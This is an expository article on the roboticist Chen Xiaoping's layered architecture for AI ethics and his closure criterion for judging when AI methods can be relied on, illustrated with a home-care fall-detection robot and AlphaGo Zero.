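# Chen Xiaoping's Layered Architecture for an AI Ethics System and His Closure Criterion

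## Who Chen Xiaoping is and what problem he set out to solve

Chen Xiaoping (陈小平) is a Chinese roboticist who directs the Robotics Laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei and heads the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI). His 2019 proposal, published in the journal 智能系统学报 (CAAI Transactions on Intelligent Systems), arranges AI ethics in layers, from a general mission at the top down to rules that bind a particular product. He pairs it with a technical test, the closure criterion, for deciding where people can rely on existing AI methods. Chen came to ethics as an engineer, which shows in both parts of the proposal. He wanted to know what a designer ought to do and whether the machine would then behave as designed.

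Chen was born in Beijing in 1955 and studied at USTC and Anhui University, according to *陳小平*, his entry in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. He has chaired the China committee of RoboCup, the international robot competition, and his technical papers range from soft robot arms to planning under uncertainty, where a program must choose actions whose results are not fully predictable. He became known for two robots, KeJia and Jia Jia. KeJia, a home service robot, won several international awards, according to Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019). Jia Jia is a lifelike humanoid nicknamed "Robot Goddess". Chen presented it at a seminar in Shanghai in 2017, and China Daily's *China hosts conference to promote AI ethical standards* (2019) includes a photo of the two there.

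Jia Jia also gave him an ethical puzzle. Hou Naizhen's Japanese-language survey of Chinese research on AI ethics, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯, 2022), describes an experiment in which people interacted with the robot. They felt clearly that it was neither a person nor a thing, and Chen concluded that a third kind of entity might be emerging. Hou doesn't give the number of participants, so the finding is hard to weigh, but Chen built on it in a September 2020 paper, arguing that ordinary users mostly do not care whether a robot's displayed emotion is real. He thought experts could hardly endorse that attitude, and he left open whether society should accept it or try to correct it.

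### The ethics committee

CAAI, which the Chinese press describes as the country's only state-level AI association, asked Chen to set up a committee and draft ethics guidelines. Sources differ on when the committee began. Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019) dates his appointment to 2018. In January 2019, the South China Morning Post's *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines* reported that the committee had held its first conference in 2018 and was due to meet again in May. Hou dates the founding to 26 May 2019. A trade magazine that carried an article by Chen in December 2019 still printed his title with the character 筹 ("in preparation"). Perhaps the work started informally in 2018, the public launch followed in May 2019 and formal approval took longer, though none of these sources gives that sequence.

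The committee drew on AI researchers and people from industry, sociology and law. It planned to begin with data services, medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and robots for the care of old people. Chen told the South China Morning Post that senior care was especially urgent. The committee intended to study these fields, publish the research and then submit a draft to policy-makers. Chen warned from the start that this would take a long time. In 2022, Hou could not yet confirm any concrete results from the committee and took Chen's own articles as the best guide to its position.

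### Principles without rules

Chen was working in a field that the Chinese government had only recently defined. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which treats laws and ethical norms as "safeguard measures" for the national AI strategy. Hou counts about fifteen uses of the word "ethics" in it. On 17 June 2019 a national expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. Tencent's researchers published their own list that July, and a group of young computer scientists in Shanghai published another, also with eight items, in August.

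There were already many AI ethics principles, in China and elsewhere. At a forum that Chen's committee held in June 2021 with a research centre at Peking University, the computer scientist Yao Xin counted 101 guiding documents on AI from the decade to 2020. Transparency was a keyword in 86 of them, and justice and fairness in 82, according to *Ethics in Digital Governance*, the Berggruen Institute's report on the meeting.

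Such a list leaves open what an engineer should do. Yao's example was hiring software. Suppose a company wants its program to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have several families of measures for this. One uses only the program's predictions, for instance whether it recommends men and women at the same rate. Another compares predictions with what later happened, for instance whether the program overlooks good candidates equally often in both groups. A program can pass the first test and fail the second, and making it fairer by either measure may make it less accurate. "Be fair" does not settle which measure to use or how much accuracy to give up. Somebody has to decide, and write the decision down in a form that a developer can follow and an inspector can check.

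Chen described this gap early, in an interview that Xinhua released in June 2019, days before the eight national principles came out. He said that the industry's capacity to put ethical guidelines in place lagged far behind its technology. He proposed building a whole system of AI ethics, with guidelines and "a set of operating mechanisms to realize them", which was a larger task than drafting another list. He wanted compulsory codes of practice, such as technical norms and product standards, at the bottom of that system. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Chen (2021) still traced familiar problems such as threats to user privacy partly to "the lag of code of practice", and partly to designers' weak ability to predict long-term effects.

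He also argued that regulators should treat AI research and AI products differently. Shortly after news of the first gene-edited babies, he told the South China Morning Post that AI differs from gene editing because its risks lie "mostly in the applications, not in the technology itself". He generalized this view at the 2021 forum. He classed a learning algorithm as research, which ordinary users never use directly, and held that such research is usually value-neutral. But when a company uses that algorithm to train a network on data from a particular industry, the network is a product, and he did not consider products neutral.

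This division is convenient for a laboratory director and open to dispute. The reading list for USTC's own ethics course, *专家推荐*, includes a 2020 paper by Piao Yi, Ye Bin and Xu Fei on the "value non-neutrality" of AI, based on an analysis of its algorithms. But the division does explain why Chen's rules apply to particular uses of AI, and why he put so much effort into asking which uses the technology is fit for.

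### Three risks

In the December 2019 article, which Hou summarises, Chen sorted public worries about AI into three risks and gave a different verdict on each.

Chen uses the term "loss of control of the technology" for the fear that machines will one day rule over people. He thought this would not happen in the short term. The prediction had not come from AI specialists, he wrote, and no solid evidence showed that it must come true. The first claim was too sweeping even then, since Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was among the specialists who had voiced the fear. But Chen held that humanity has to face the possibility in the long term, and that objective scientific study would serve it better than speculation. Some of his Chinese contemporaries were far more alarmed. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had argued in 2018 that a super-AI able to reflect on its whole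 system would be a mortal danger to humanity, and proposed building self-destruct programs into AI. Chen's calmer view fits his idea of what an ethics committee is for. He had told the South China Morning Post that ethics research was worth doing for technologies that might be widely used within ten or twenty years, but unnecessary if application were far off.

According to Chen, misuse of AI was already happening. His term is broader than the English word "misuse" and covers harm to users that arises because a technology is immature or lacks ethical controls, so a company can "misuse" AI without bad intent. Chen's examples were data privacy, safety and fairness. At the 2021 forum, Yao Xin cited Google's photo software, which labelled human beings as gorillas in 2015, and an Amazon recruitment program, whose bias against women caused an uproar in 2018. Chen blamed such failures on a poor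 grasp of AI ethics among scientists, companies and regulators, and on the absence of norms to guide them.

Chen argued that new industries have always had troubles at the start, that only further development of the technology and the industry can remove them, and that slowing the industry down would merely delay the solution. But if missing norms are part of the cause, growth alone will not supply them. The argument holds only if "development" includes writing and enforcing rules, which is presumably what Chen meant, since he was setting up a committee to draft some. Even then, development would do little for people harmed before the rules catch up.

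Chen's third category is loss of control of the application, in which AI systems may all work as intended and still harm society because so many organisations adopt them at once. His example is mass unemployment, where AI takes over the work of large numbers of people who cannot find new jobs quickly. He did not think this was a reason to hold AI back. He wrote that much factory work is simple, mechanical and against human nature, and that companies were already struggling to find people willing to do it. He attributed the pressure on jobs to the relocation of industry and rising productivity, and regarded the use of AI under those conditions as unavoidable.

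This reasoning also has a gap, because a shortage of willing workers in some factories does not help people who lose jobs they wanted to keep. Chen had raised this problem in the June 2019 interview with Xinhua, when he asked how to balance gains in efficiency against the social costs of unemployment. By 2021 he had come to think that rules for AI could not solve it on their own. According to the Berggruen Institute, he argued that ethical constraints can deal with simple problems such as data security, but that deeper conflicts between commerce and ethics call for a different way of organising innovation.

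### Search and neural networks

Of the three risks, engineers can do the most in advance about misuse through immature technology, provided they can tell when a method is ready for a job. How they can tell depends on how the method works. In *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新*, a paper on AI in manufacturing, Chen (2024) divides AI methods into two classes, as he had done in earlier work. Brute-force methods (强力法) reason or search over a model that people have written out. Training methods (训练法) fit an artificial neural network to data.

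A river puzzle from the same paper shows how search works. A farmer with two chickens has a boat that holds one person and two animals, and he must get everyone across in as few crossings as possible. A programmer first writes a model that specifies the possible states (which bank the farmer, the boat and each chicken are on), the actions the farmer may take, and the state each action leads to. The program starts with everyone on the near bank and works out every state it can reach in one crossing. There are four, because the farmer can row alone, with either chicken, or with both. In the fourth state everyone is across, so the program stops and reports that one crossing is enough. If none of the four had been the goal, it would have moved on to the states two crossings away, and so on.

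Chen calls brute-force methods explainable because anyone can inspect each step of such a search. He also calls them logically reliable, meaning that if the input is true, the output is true. But if the real boat leaks and the model doesn't include leaks, the program will produce a plan that is correct for the model but fails on the real crossing.

A neural network starts without a hand-written model of this kind. It is a very large mathematical formula that turns numbers into other numbers, for example the pixels of a photograph into a score for "cat". Its output also depends on adjustable values called parameters. Chen puts their number at several billion to several hundred billion in the networks behind large language models, the systems that generate text. A training program sets the parameters automatically. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired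 one, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

For language, the desired output is usually the next word. Chen illustrates the idea with a collection of two sentences. "I want to go online, please open the browser" makes up 60 per cent of the text, and "I want to listen to songs, please turn on the speaker" makes up the other 40. A program can extract from these how strongly words are associated. "I" occurs with "want" every time, with "go online" at a strength of 0.6 and with "listen to songs" at 0.4. If the program then has to continue "I want to listen to songs, please turn on", the verb doesn't help it choose, because Chinese uses the same word, 打开, for opening a browser and switching on a speaker. But "listen to songs" always occurs with "speaker", so the program picks "speaker", and on this collection it will be right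 every time. A user who wanted to hear the songs in a browser would still get "speaker", because neither sentence covers that case.

Some systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all human players of the board game Go in 2017, trained a network on games against itself to estimate which side was winning, and used those estimates to guide a search through the legal moves. Both methods suit Go because its rules are complete and the program can play itself as often as needed. A home with an elderly person in it has no complete set of rules, and a robot can't practice there without limit. Chen, who had spent years building robots for such homes, based his closure criterion on that difference.

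## The layers of the proposed ethics system

The closure criterion does not specify what designers should aim for. To address that question, Chen proposed a three-level structure in the June 2019 interview published as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). The basic mission is at the top, followed by ethical rules and then compulsory codes of practice for particular applications. Hou, summarising Chen's December 2019 magazine article, gives the same order under slightly different names: a basic mission, ethical principles, and detailed rules for research and implementation. This outline comes from those two accounts, not from the 2019 journal paper.

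### Mission, principles and codes

The mission in Chen's system is to give AI ethical support and so further its harmonious coexistence with human well-being. He wrote it himself, without deriving it from anything higher, and expected it to stay the same for a long time. It gives the people who draft the principles a purpose to check them against, but it is far too general for an inspector to fail a product on.

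Chen's committee was responsible for drafting the principles. One difficulty was foreseeing the risks. A humanoid robot might one day join people's daily lives, he said in Shine's *Committee to prepare draft ethics guide*, but "no one knows for sure what kind of risks it may bring". Principles at this level apply across industries. An example is "respect for privacy", from the government's 2019 list, although a different committee wrote it. In September 2021 that government committee issued the more detailed *New Generation AI Ethics Norms*, which contain six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. In Chen's structure, these norms would fall between principles and codes.

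The codes come from applying the principles to a specific use of AI. Chen listed technical norms, product standards and industry regulation, but in the interview he did not say who should write them. Normally committees of engineers write the first two and government agencies write the third. Chen has ties to the engineers, since he also directs the Robot Technical Standard Innovation Base, according to his Berggruen Institute fellowship profile, *Xiaoping Chen*. Only this bottom level is compulsory, so a principle binds a company only as far as someone has written it into a code.

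The title of the 2019 paper mentions "key issues" as well as an architecture. In the interview, Chen put these issues as questions. He asked what people should consider as AI's abilities grow and their own responsibility grows with them. He also asked how to use AI on major social problems, naming industrial upgrading, an ageing population, the uneven distribution of resources and unbalanced economic development. The second question has little to do with what to forbid, which explains why his mission has two halves.

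### Doing good as well as preventing harm

Chen takes the mission to mean both encouraging AI to do good and preventing it from doing harm. He told Xinhua that AI ethics should aim at "maximizing benefits" and not merely restrict what companies can deploy. At the 2021 forum he argued that since ethics covers both what a person should and shouldn't do, AI ethics ought to cover both too. He thought the better question was whether AI can bring about the changes that humanity needs.

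A more practical argument for Chen's view is that if ethics consists only of prohibitions, a company breaks no rule by never building a care robot, or by building one only for the rich. An old man who falls in his kitchen may then lie there until somebody happens to call. In Chen's view, AI ethics has failed this man if the technology to help him was feasible.

But "maximize benefits" is a much stronger instruction than "do some good", and Chen does not say how to weigh it against preventing harm. If harm is simply subtracted from the benefits, a company could justify filming everything in the old man's flat by pointing to the falls it detected. If preventing harm is a fixed limit, some benefits are ruled out however large they are. Chen's statements fit either reading, but the difference matters once somebody has to write a rule for an actual product.

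### Privacy in a home-care robot

The following illustration is not Chen's own. A company makes a robot that uses a camera to watch for falls in the flat of an 82-year-old woman who lives alone. The company could protect her privacy completely by removing the camera, but then the robot might miss a fall, and the mission includes helping her. So the people drafting the principles can't simply ban cameras in homes.

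They might settle on "respect privacy", which lawyers have made more exact. At the 2021 forum, the legal scholar Xu Ke described the duties in China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed that August. According to the Berggruen Institute, he said that a company needs a person's informed consent to build a profile of them, and must make the profile no more detailed than necessary. If a program makes decisions about people without human intervention, they should have the right to know, receive an explanation, refuse, and have a human step in.

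An inspector still cannot test for "no more detailed than necessary", but could test a product standard. The standard might require the robot to analyse images on board and erase them within ten seconds unless it detects a fall. In the bathroom, the robot would have to switch to a depth sensor, which measures distances and takes no pictures. After a fall, it would send the woman's daughter a text message, and open a video link only if the woman agreed or failed to answer within thirty seconds. An inspector could stage some falls, then search the robot's memory for images that it should have erased. The erasure rule comes from the principle of privacy, and the exception for emergencies comes from the half of the mission that concerns doing good.

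All of this depends on the robot recognising a fall, and Chen intends the closure criterion to supply the technical basis for that. It also depends on the robot's designers having considered privacy. In 2021 Chen blamed such problems on the lag in codes of practice and on "ethical non-closedness in the traditional design paradigm". He seems to mean that engineers conventionally specify what a product must do but not its ethical effects. For example, a conventional specification might require the fall robot to detect 95 per cent of falls within five seconds. A robot could meet that target while streaming video of the bathroom to the company's server. Chen's paper cites a 2011 article by Noëmi Manders-Huits on the difficulty of building moral values into design. The article belongs to a line of work called value-sensitive design, in which designers treat such values as requirements from the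 start.

### The panoramic dynamic view

Standards written for one robot will need revising as new robots replace it. In the December 2019 article, Chen described how the levels change over time, using what he called the "panoramic dynamic view" (全景动态观) of AI ethics. Hou describes this view as a guiding principle for setting up research institutions. Researchers work within the principles and detailed rules. Companies turn their results into products, and the products create new social demand, which leads to more research. With the fall robot, a family that has come to trust the alarm might want the robot to remind the woman to take her pills. The robot would need her medical records to do this, so engineers would have new technical work to do and somebody would have to write a new privacy rule.

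Chen wanted to divide the research between technical institutes, which would develop AI in compliance with the ethical provisions, and ethics institutes, which would write and improve those provisions.

There is a good case for this separation, and some of the evidence came from Chen's 2021 forum. Liu Xiao of McGill University described "ethics owners", employees who study AI ethics inside technology companies and must work within their employer's culture and incentives. One of her examples was Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru after a disagreement with management over a paper on language processing. An ethicist employed outside the company would not face that pressure.

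But an ethicist who works separately from the engineers may hear about a design only when it is too late to change it. Cao Jianfeng of the Tencent Research Institute told the same forum about companies that were bringing ethics work in-house, with internal review groups and tools that engineers use to build fairness or privacy into a product as they make it. Chen's division gives the ethics institutes the job of writing rules but, as Hou summarises it, not the power to stop a project.

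The cycle also has no obvious place for refusing a demand. Liu Xiao mentioned an article by the journalist Karen Hao, who argued that Facebook lacked a sincere motive to stop its algorithms from recommending false or extremist content because its business depends on keeping users engaged. People who click on such content are expressing a kind of demand, and a company that serves that demand will get more of it. Chen would presumably say that the principles should rule this out, but they would then have to be strong enough to stop a company from offering a profitable product.

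### From profit to Gong-Yi innovation

Nine months later Chen revised the scheme in a paper in the September 2020 issue of 哲学研究 (Philosophical Research). According to its title in USTC's reading list, the paper covers the goals, tasks and paths of building AI ethics under six topics. Hou notes that Chen based this version on the panoramic dynamic view but no longer mentioned separate research bodies. Chen instead stressed a move from "traditional innovation", which pursues only economic benefit, to Gong-Yi innovation (公义创新), which also pursues social benefit and allows for different cultural traditions.

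Hou gives no reason for the omission, but it fits his view that products raise ethical problems that research usually does not. If the problems start with products, who pays for a product matters more than who supervises the laboratory.

Chen explained the problem using the work of Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who described innovation as new combinations of productive resources. In Chen's account, this kind of innovation is efficient. Companies profit, the state collects taxes and users get what they want. But companies neglect needs that don't pay well, such as care of the aged and long-term employment. Chen also associated this system with digital divides, hardening class lines and a "low desire society". He concluded that the system causes more numerous and more serious ethical problems than the technology does.

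Gong-Yi innovation fills a gap in the three levels. A product standard can stop a company from selling a robot that films people in the bathroom, but it can't make a company build a robot for people who can't afford one. Codes of practice mostly serve the half of the mission that concerns preventing harm, and Chen relies on Gong-Yi innovation for the other half.

He took the concept from three traditions: "Dao" in Daoism, "Ren" (humaneness) in Confucianism, and "Justice" in Greek philosophy. At the forum he defined it as a just combination of market and non-market factors. That definition is vague, but the references in his 2021 paper, which include Siobhan O'Mahony's Stanford thesis on community-managed software projects, give some idea of what he may have had in mind. Volunteers and companies can both contribute to such a project, and anyone may be able to use the result. Care is a harder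 case because each extra hour of helping someone wash takes an hour of somebody's time, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing.

Chen nevertheless applied the idea to aged care in 2021, offering "a solution to the plight of aged care" to illustrate the "tremendous potential and effectiveness" of Gong-Yi innovation. For the fall robot, such a combination might have the city pay for the machine, the manufacturer earn a modest fee for maintenance, and younger pensioners nearby answer the alarms. Although a proposal can show the idea's potential, showing its effectiveness would take a trial that compares it with an ordinary subsidy, which is how governments already pay for much that markets neglect.

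Chen's abstract presents the link between innovation in Schumpeter's sense and many of the ethical risks of AI as a discovery. The link may be new, but economists have long studied needs that markets fail to meet. At the forum, Chen also classed algorithmic fairness among the "simple" problems, which is odd because Yao Xin's hiring example suggests it is hard.

### Who decides, and who enforces

Suppose the woman with the robot has early dementia. Her daughter wants to watch the video at any time, and the woman says no. Safety and privacy now conflict. In Chen's structure the mission guides the principles and the principles guide the codes, but no principle outranks another. Appealing to the mission doesn't resolve the conflict either, because it can support both sides.

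Other Chinese debates of the time show what a ranking would involve. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu, whose "Confucian Robotic Ethics" appeared in Chinese translation in 2018, put three rules for robots in order. As Hou reports them, a robot must first fulfil its assigned role. If it has another option, it should also avoid doing what people would most dislike. Subject to both rules, it should help people who are trying to become morally better. This order settles some hard cases. For example, a self-driving car's role is to keep its passengers safe, so it should not sacrifice them by driving into a tree to save several pedestrians.

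Wu Tongli objected that the car might rightly give priority to a child or a pregnant woman on the road, and that Liu had turned virtues that depend on context into fixed rules. Fang Xudong thought a robot that puts its role above everything could become indifferent to morality. He contrasted this with the Confucian classic *Mencius*, in which anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity. Chen avoids these objections by not ranking his principles, but this leaves the choice to whoever writes the code. For the fall robot, that could be the manufacturer's own engineers.

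Enforcement is the other open question. Chen calls the codes compulsory, but CAAI is an academic association and cannot fine anyone. Some of his contemporaries gave the law a larger role. Liu, Yang and Gao (2021) proposed combining ethical supervision with law and policy through supervisory bodies at several levels. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2021), in *Analysis and Strategy*, added legal regulation, technical support and education to ethical norms. Chen's own list includes industry regulation, so he allowed a role for the state. The state has since drafted rules requiring organisations that build AI to set up or outsource ethics review committees, as translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Such a committee could delay the fall robot, but without a code for home care its members would have to settle the dispute between mother and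 daughter themselves.

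## The closure criterion and how it is applied

An ethics code for home care is no use if the robot can't tell a fall from a nap. Chen's closure criterion tests whether existing AI is fit for such a job. It applies to a scenario, meaning a bounded setting together with a task, and not to a machine on its own. A scenario is closed (封闭) if its designers can fully specify it in advance for the method they intend to use. In an open scenario, a method may still work much of the time, but nobody can count on it.

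Chen set out the criterion in two Chinese journals in early 2020 and discussed it again in his textbook 人工智能伦理导引 (Introduction to AI Ethics) and in his 2021 paper.

### Three conditions for each method

Brute-force methods need a good model and training methods need good data, so Chen gives three conditions for each. For brute-force methods, they come to this:

- A finite number of fixed factors describes the scenario, and designers can ignore everything else.
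- These factors obey laws that designers can write into a model.
- The model's predictions are close enough to reality for the purpose at hand.

The farmer's river crossing meets all three conditions if the boat is sound. If the boat leaks, a model that omits leaks fails the first condition, because the water in the boat is another factor that designers can't ignore.

For training methods, the conditions are:

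- There is a complete and fixed standard for evaluating the system's output.
- A finite data set represents all the other cases that can arise in the scenario.
- A network meets the standard after training on that data set.

Here nobody has to know the laws of the scenario. No one can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels depict a cat, but people can agree on which photographs show cats and collect a great many of them. However, the designers need data that represents cases they have never seen.

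That requirement is hard to meet. *为何学习程序会被愚弄* (2016), a column on why learning programs get fooled in the magazine 科技导报, gives a simple example. Suppose the true rule is Z = X² − Y, but a program has only two samples. In the first, X = 2, Y = 3 and Z = 1. In the second, X = 4, Y = 7 and Z = 9. The rule Z = 2Y − 5 also fits both samples, but when X = 3 and Y = 5, it gives 5, while the true rule gives 4. A third sample could eliminate this wrong rule, though other wrong rules would fit all three. The samples represent the remaining cases only if something else, such as the design of the network, steers the program towards the right rule.

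### AlphaGo Zero

Chen's worked example is AlphaGo Zero. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was trained on millions of positions from human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started with only the rules of Go, according to Quanta Magazine (2018).

A Go board has 361 points. A player may place a stone on an empty point or pass, so the program has 362 possible outputs. For any position, its network produces a probability for each output and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. In each one, it follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, takes the network's estimate for that position, and updates its averages for the moves that led there. It then favours the move it has explored most.

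At the end of the game the rules settle who won, and the training program adjusts the network. It pushes the estimate v for each position towards the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It also pushes the network's probabilities p towards π, the proportions in which the search explored the moves. Apart from a small term that discourages large parameters, the quantity it reduces is:

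(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The sum runs over the 362 moves. If the network's estimate was 0.4 and the player went on to win, the first part is 0.6², or 0.36. A perfect estimate would make it zero. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets.

Press accounts give two scores for AlphaGo Zero's matches. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* reported that it won all 100 games against its predecessor, while Xinmin Weekly (2020) gave the score as 89 to 11 after 29 million games of self-play. Both are right, because DeepMind trained two versions. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017), one version played 4.9 million games in three days and won 100 to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee. A larger version played 29 million games over forty days and beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger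 opponent, by 89 to 11. Chen's figure of 29 million therefore corresponds to the 89 to 11 score.

Go fully meets the brute-force conditions. The factors are the state of each point, whose turn it is and the recent positions, which matter because the rules forbid some repetitions. The predictions are exact, since a stone has the same effect in a simulation as on a real board. Yet brute force alone could not have mastered the game. Xinmin Weekly gives 250 options a turn and up to 150 turns a game, or about 10³⁶⁰ possible games. So a scenario can be closed for a brute-force method that would never finish the calculation, because Chen's three conditions guarantee that the model is right but not that it produces an answer in time.

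The training method got round this. Go has a complete standard of evaluation, because the rules determine a winner, and self-play supplied the data.

### How much the program learned by itself

Chen concludes from the need for closure that the abilities of existing AI are "not completely obtained through autonomous learning". His example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to show how far a machine could get without human examples. People had still done part of the work before the first game. Silver and his co-authors listed what they had supplied: the exact rules, the method of scoring, a 19-by-19 grid for representing the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The program needed the rules to run its simulations and the scoring to have anything to learn from.

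Birhane and Sumpter (2022) go further in *The games we play*. They hold that no model is fully closed once one counts the engineers who set up and monitor such a system, the earlier research behind it and the computing power it consumes.

One can object that a child who takes up Go also gets the rules from somebody else, and we still say she learned to play well by herself. AlphaGo Zero's strategy likewise came entirely from self-play. DeepMind's later program MuZero even learned to predict the effects of moves without having the rules available in its search, though it still trained in games whose rules fixed the legal moves and the winner. Chen's conclusion is therefore weak as a claim about strategy, but it holds up well as a warning about where else the method will work, since no rulebook determines when a robot in a kitchen, for example, has succeeded.

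### Scenarios that fail a condition

Birhane and Sumpter drew a similar boundary independently of Chen. They use "Closed ML" for machine learning in which people feed data to a model and then let it learn with little intervention. They write that it succeeds on tasks "where it is easy to draw a boundary", such as board games.

Their contrasting case is software that predicts criminal behaviour. It fails Chen's requirement for a complete and fixed standard, since what counts as a crime depends on who makes the law and changes over time. They mention the changes in attitudes and law on homosexuality in the West. A network could match last year's criminal records perfectly and still be wrong about what anyone should treat as a crime, and more data would not correct this.

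A standard can also be missing because people can't agree on one. Hou describes Zhao Tingyang's argument about a self-driving car that must choose between its passengers and a pedestrian who has broken the traffic rules. Zhao held that if the technology can't protect both, no rule that people choose for the car will satisfy them.

The fall robot has a different weakness, which is its training data. Doctors could agree on a standard for what counts as a fall, but most recordings would probably come from healthy volunteers who drop onto mats. A robot could recognise every fall in those recordings and still miss an 82-year-old who slides slowly off a chair while holding on to the table, with a blanket hiding her legs from the camera.

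Xinmin Weekly reports one expert's view that AlphaGo Zero's method can in principle master any human skill in which the player has complete information and the states and actions are countable. This boundary is narrower than Chen's. Poker falls outside it because players can't see one another's cards, but poker seems to meet Chen's criterion, since a designer can list the cards, state the rules and calculate the odds. Programs have beaten leading poker professionals since 2017, which suggests that Chen was right not to require complete information.

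### Strong closure

Closure concerns whether a method can work. Chen also requires strong closure (强封闭性) before he treats an application as ready for wide use. Strong closure adds two practical conditions: errors must not be fatal, and the application's prerequisites, such as data, must be mature.

The maturity requirement distinguishes what is possible from what someone has done. It may be possible to assemble a representative set of recordings of old people falling, in which case the scenario might be closed. But if no company or hospital has collected the recordings, a robot that depends on them is not ready.

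The requirement about errors exists because "close enough" still leaves room for mistakes. AlphaGo Zero can lose a game without anyone getting hurt, but if the fall robot misses a fall, the woman may lie on the floor all night and die. The robot would therefore fail this requirement even if it met all the others.

This seems too strict if the alternative is no alarm at all. A robot that detects nine falls in ten would leave her better off, and Chen's own mission for AI ethics includes doing good. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to her whole care arrangement, including the robot. Suppose a neighbour already telephones every morning and evening. If the calls continue, she waits some hours for help after a missed fall, which is bad but less often fatal. If the family cancels the calls because they trust the robot, a missed fall becomes much more dangerous. So an inspector would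 have to check what people stop doing once they have the robot, as well as its error rate.

### Making an open scenario closed

When a scenario doesn't meet the conditions, engineers can redesign the environment or narrow the task until it does. Factories did this long before modern AI. A clamp that holds each part in exactly the same place removes the need for a robot to find the part.

In the woman's flat, the company could change the environment by fitting pressure sensors under the bathroom floor. It could also narrow the task, so that the system might only have to detect that someone has been lying on that floor for more than a minute. The designers would no longer need data on all the ways people fall, because the system would just have to distinguish a person lying down from a person standing up or a pile of wet towels, which is much easier.

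Weather forecasting shows how much the choice of task matters when nobody can change the environment. Birhane and Sumpter cite research which found that closed machine learning is better at predicting the next few hours from sensor readings, while models that include atmospheric physics are better over days or weeks. For long-term climate change, they expect a purely data-driven system to be dangerously inaccurate, because it becomes unstable outside the range of its data. The atmosphere is the same in all three cases, but past readings represent the next few hours fairly well and the coming decades poorly.

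Narrowing the task leaves some situations uncovered, however. The bathroom sensor does nothing for a woman who collapses in bed, and her daughter needs to know about this limitation. Designers can also create a false appearance of closure by simplifying the model without changing the world it will operate in. A company that deletes every recording with a dog in it will have a tidier data set, but its system will still encounter some customers' dogs. Birhane and Sumpter make a similar complaint about crime prediction, where developers treat "criminality" as something they can define unambiguously and freeze in time.

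Birhane and Sumpter argue that nobody can close a complex system permanently, because the system keeps changing. If the woman started using a walking frame or took in a lodger, somebody would have to check the conditions again.

### Safety and ethical non-closedness

Chen's approach to safety follows from this. If a method works whenever its conditions hold, then a failure means that somebody applied it where those conditions didn't hold. The remedy is to check the scenario before deployment, and the responsibility lies with the people who chose it. This fits his broad sense of "misuse". Other Chinese writers also wanted limits, including Du Yanyong, whose 2016 proposals, as summarised by Hou, were to restrict both AI's range of uses and its level of intelligence. Chen's criterion can be used to decide the range of uses, but it is not a reason to cap intelligence.

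But some harms occur even when a method is used within its conditions. A component may break, or a criminal may use a system that works perfectly. A system that meets a bad standard is a more awkward case, because Chen's conditions don't require the standard to be good. Suppose a company trains a program to recommend whatever videos people will watch longest. Minutes watched is a complete and fixed standard, so if the data are representative and the network meets the standard, the scenario is closed. The program may still show a depressed teenager videos that make him worse.

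Chen's idea of "ethical non-closedness" applies to the video program, which is technically closed because its designers specified what it must do, but ethically open because they did not specify its effects on viewers. Making a design ethically closed may mean it is no longer technically closed. The designers could add viewers' well-being to the standard, but they would then need a complete and fixed measure of well-being, which nobody has.

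The other two causes of ethical problems that Chen named in 2021, late codes and poor foresight, need different remedies. If a code is late, a committee can write it. Long-term effects are harder to address because they may not show up in any test before launch. A daughter who trusts the fall robot might visit her mother less, and after two years the mother might be safer and lonelier. No specification of the robot would have covered this unless somebody had thought of it first, so the company could find out only by going back to ask them.

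### Whether anyone can check

For training methods, Chen's conditions are sufficient almost by definition. If the standard is complete, the data represent every other case, and the network meets the standard, it is hard to see what could go wrong by that standard. But it is difficult to know that the conditions hold.

Whether they are necessary depends on what "rely on" means. Birhane and Sumpter describe a common model of football that treats goals as independent random events, occurring at a rate that depends on the quality of the two teams. If a team averages 1.5 goals a match, the model gives it a 22 per cent chance (e⁻¹·⁵) of not scoring. The model leaves out injuries, tactics and nearly everything else about the match. Bookmakers still make money with it because they only need to be right on average, but a player can't use it to predict where the next pass will go.

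Chen could answer that the model's predictions are "close enough" for a bookmaker, so the scenario is closed for that purpose. This is a fair reading of his conditions. But if people call a scenario closed whenever a system succeeds and open whenever one fails, the criterion can never be wrong, and it can't help anyone decide in advance. It is useful only if designers write down the purpose, the factors and the acceptable error before they know the results.

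They can do this with some confidence for brute-force methods in an artificial world, such as a board game, because they can read the rules. In the physical world, they also have to show that whatever they left out doesn't matter. Birhane and Sumpter argue that there is no value-free way to know this.

Data are even harder to check. Suppose the company tests its robot on 3,000 falls and it misses none. If its true error rate were one in a thousand, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the company can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. But the calculation assumes that the test falls resemble the falls that will happen in customers' homes, which is what the company needed to establish. If volunteers staged all 3,000, the result is little evidence that the robot would detect the woman sliding off her chair.

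Deliberate searches for failures help and have found some strange ones. The 科技导报 column describes networks that could identify most photographs after training on more than a million, but labelled specially constructed images as starfish, baseballs and electric guitars. It also mentions a rumour that Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo came from a move that happened to exploit a similar weakness.

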